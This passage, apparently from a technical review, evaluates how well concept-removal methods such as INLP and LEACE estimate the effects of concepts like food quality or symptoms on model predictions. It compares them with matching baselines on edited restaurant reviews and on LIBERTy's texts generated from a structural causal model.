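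The researchers trained models to predict the ratings and measured how the edits changed the predictions. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star increase in people's ratings. The researchers then tested whether explanation methods could estimate the effects on predictions for individual reviews without using the edited versions.

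The simplest baseline, matching, compares the model's outputs on the original review and on a different review that has the desired description of the food and the same labels for everything else. Another baseline, S-Learner, fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four labels. The table shows the errors for BERT. The direction error is 0 if the estimated and actual changes in the probabilities point the same way and about 1 if they are unrelated. The size error compares only how large the two changes are, and the combined error is the distance between the two changes.

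| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

INLP was about as good as matching at estimating the direction of an effect, but worse than a random guess at estimating its size. Its estimates were probably much too small, whereas in the tests with gender and race they were too large. That would explain why the combined error is only slightly larger than the size error, since the direction of an estimate hardly matters when the estimate is close to zero.

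There are two likely reasons. The first is that INLP can only estimate what happens when a review stops mentioning the food, but in about two-fifths of the pairs of edited texts, the change is between good and bad. Changing the food from good to bad lowered BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, while removing the mention of good food lowered it by only 0.82. The second is that Abraham and colleagues define INLP's estimate with a new output classifier trained on the edited vectors, and this classifier can compensate for some of the lost information.

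INLP's success with direction did not carry over to every model. On GPT-2, its direction error was 1.00, no better than guessing.

Guerner and colleagues tested whether inserting a new value works better than removing the old one. They took the new concept component from reviews with the desired value. The next table shows their results for BERT, again with five-star ratings.

| Edit | Direction error | Size error |
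|---|---|---|
| INLP, removal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| INLP, new value inserted | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| LEACE, removal | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LEACE, new value inserted | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Each pair of rows uses the same directions, so the improvement must come from giving the edit a target value. With a target value, both methods estimated the direction of the effect slightly better than matching did, though matching was still much better at estimating its size. The gains were uneven in other models. On GPT-2, the direction errors stayed at 0.99, and inserting a value increased INLP's size error from 0.58 to 0.66.

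These concepts are also harder to isolate than grammatical number. When Guerner and colleagues deleted LEACE's direction for an aspect of the restaurant from GPT-2 large or Llama 2, the models kept 60% to 84% of their other information about the next word, compared with essentially all of it when the deleted direction was for number.

### Texts generated from a causal model

A worker who edits a review has to guess what its author would have written if the food had been different. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this by generating both texts from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that specify how each concept depends on others and on random noise. In their dataset of interviews with nurses, for example, a nurse's age affects how long she has worked, and both affect her seniority. They create each pair of texts as follows:

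1. Draw random noise and use the equations to calculate the value of every concept.
2. Give GPT-4o these values, a description of a person and an outline, and have it write the text.
3. Change one concept, keep the same noise, and recalculate every concept that depends on the one changed.
4. Have GPT-4o write the new text from the same description and outline. It always chooses the most probable token, so chance plays no part in the difference.

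The other two datasets contain personal statements from job applicants and posts in which people describe their symptoms. Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on the symptoms. They reason that removing a concept amounts to making it absent, which makes sense for a headache but not for gender or occupation. LEACE also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so they ran it on three models they had trained themselves. They ran most other methods on five models.

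The table gives the results for predicting a disease from the symptoms. The error is the average of the three kinds of error used for the restaurant reviews. The ranking score measures how often a method correctly picks which of two changes would raise the probability of a given disease more, so guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with vectors trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
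| Matching, with predicted concept labels | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching, with general sentence vectors | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

LEACE did much worse than every form of matching. It was more useful for finding which symptoms mattered most across the whole dataset. For DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, two of the three symptoms LEACE ranked highest were among the three with the largest actual effects.

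The restriction to symptoms does not fully solve the problem, because LEACE moves the groups with and without a symptom to the overall average, as it does with grammatical number, instead of making the symptom absent. Its estimates therefore depend on how common a symptom is, even if the model relies on every symptom equally. This could explain some of the errors in the estimates' size and ranking, although Toker and colleagues do not test it.

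### Errors in the edited texts

The effects measured from edited texts are only as accurate as the edits. In one pair from the restaurant reviews, workers were supposed to change the ambiance from bad to unmentioned. Instead, the text went from "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the typical rating rose from one star to five. Nearly all of that increase comes from the change in the writer's overall opinion, so a method that correctly estimated the effect of ambiance would score badly on this pair.

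Most edits were better than this, and in 99% of edits, most raters agreed that the text had the intended value for the aspect. But different workers made the same change in different ways. For 176 pairs of edits with the same original and goal, the two ratings mostly differed by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues consider this a minor problem. That is reasonable for average effects, where such differences largely cancel, but less so for individual effects. Changing the noise from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by only 0.75 stars on average, so a one-star difference between two workers' edits is not small.

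Toker and colleagues object more generally to edits by people. Earlier research found that a language model's rewrites gave the best estimates on the restaurant reviews, but such rewrites did worst on the symptoms. They suggest that people and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the concept, so methods that edit like people score better on the reviews. Similarly, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that such datasets usually depend on people's judgement of a concept, and instead treats the language model as a causal model that can generate the alternative text.

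Generated texts don't always convey the intended concept values. People who checked them could find or infer 94% of the values on average, but only 85% in the statements by job applicants. Under the equations, changing one concept also often changes others. In the job applications, a different gender can lead to a different education, so the measured effect of gender includes its effect through education. Removing only gender from a vector should give a different result.

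### The text and the layer

Even a perfect pair of texts doesn't measure how much a model relies on one layer's encoding of a concept. Suppose a model's final vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 if a review praises the food and $-1$ if the review criticises it. An earlier layer has already added this food value to a similar, independent value for the service, and the second coordinate is their sum. The output score is the second coordinate.

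Rewriting praise for the food as criticism lowers the score by 2, which correctly shows that the model relies on the food. Deleting the first coordinate changes nothing, which is also correct because the output layer does not use that coordinate. If praise and criticism are equally common, LEACE removes the food's contribution from both coordinates and lowers the score by 1. This is a good estimate of what would happen if the opinion of the food were unknown, but it is not evidence that the output layer uses the first coordinate. A good score on these benchmarks therefore supports using removal to estimate the effect of a concept in the text, but not to find out which encoding a layer uses.

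For the same reason, an estimate that is too small is weak evidence against removal. The edit may come after the model has already used the concept, or the benchmark may compare good food with bad while the edit only removes information about food quality. Such differences could explain most of INLP's errors in estimating the size of effects on the restaurant reviews.

The direction of the effect is a fairer test, because removing praise for the food should lower a rating, just as replacing it with criticism does. INLP does fairly well on this test with BERT but fails with GPT-2. LEACE also fails, and these failures count against both methods. LEACE's poor ranking of symptoms is harder to interpret, because the ranking also depends on how common each symptom is.

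An estimate far above the effect in the text is usually stronger evidence against removal. Such an estimate could be correct if the concept affected the output by two routes that normally cancel and the edit blocked only one of them. But cancelling routes would not easily explain why INLP's estimate for race was about 0.6 whether or not the classifier had learned to use race. A more likely explanation is that the edit damaged other information or that the classifier was changed.

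Matching's better scores are a reason to prefer it for estimating the effect of changing a text. But matching can't replace removal for studying a particular layer, because it only compares the model's outputs on different texts.
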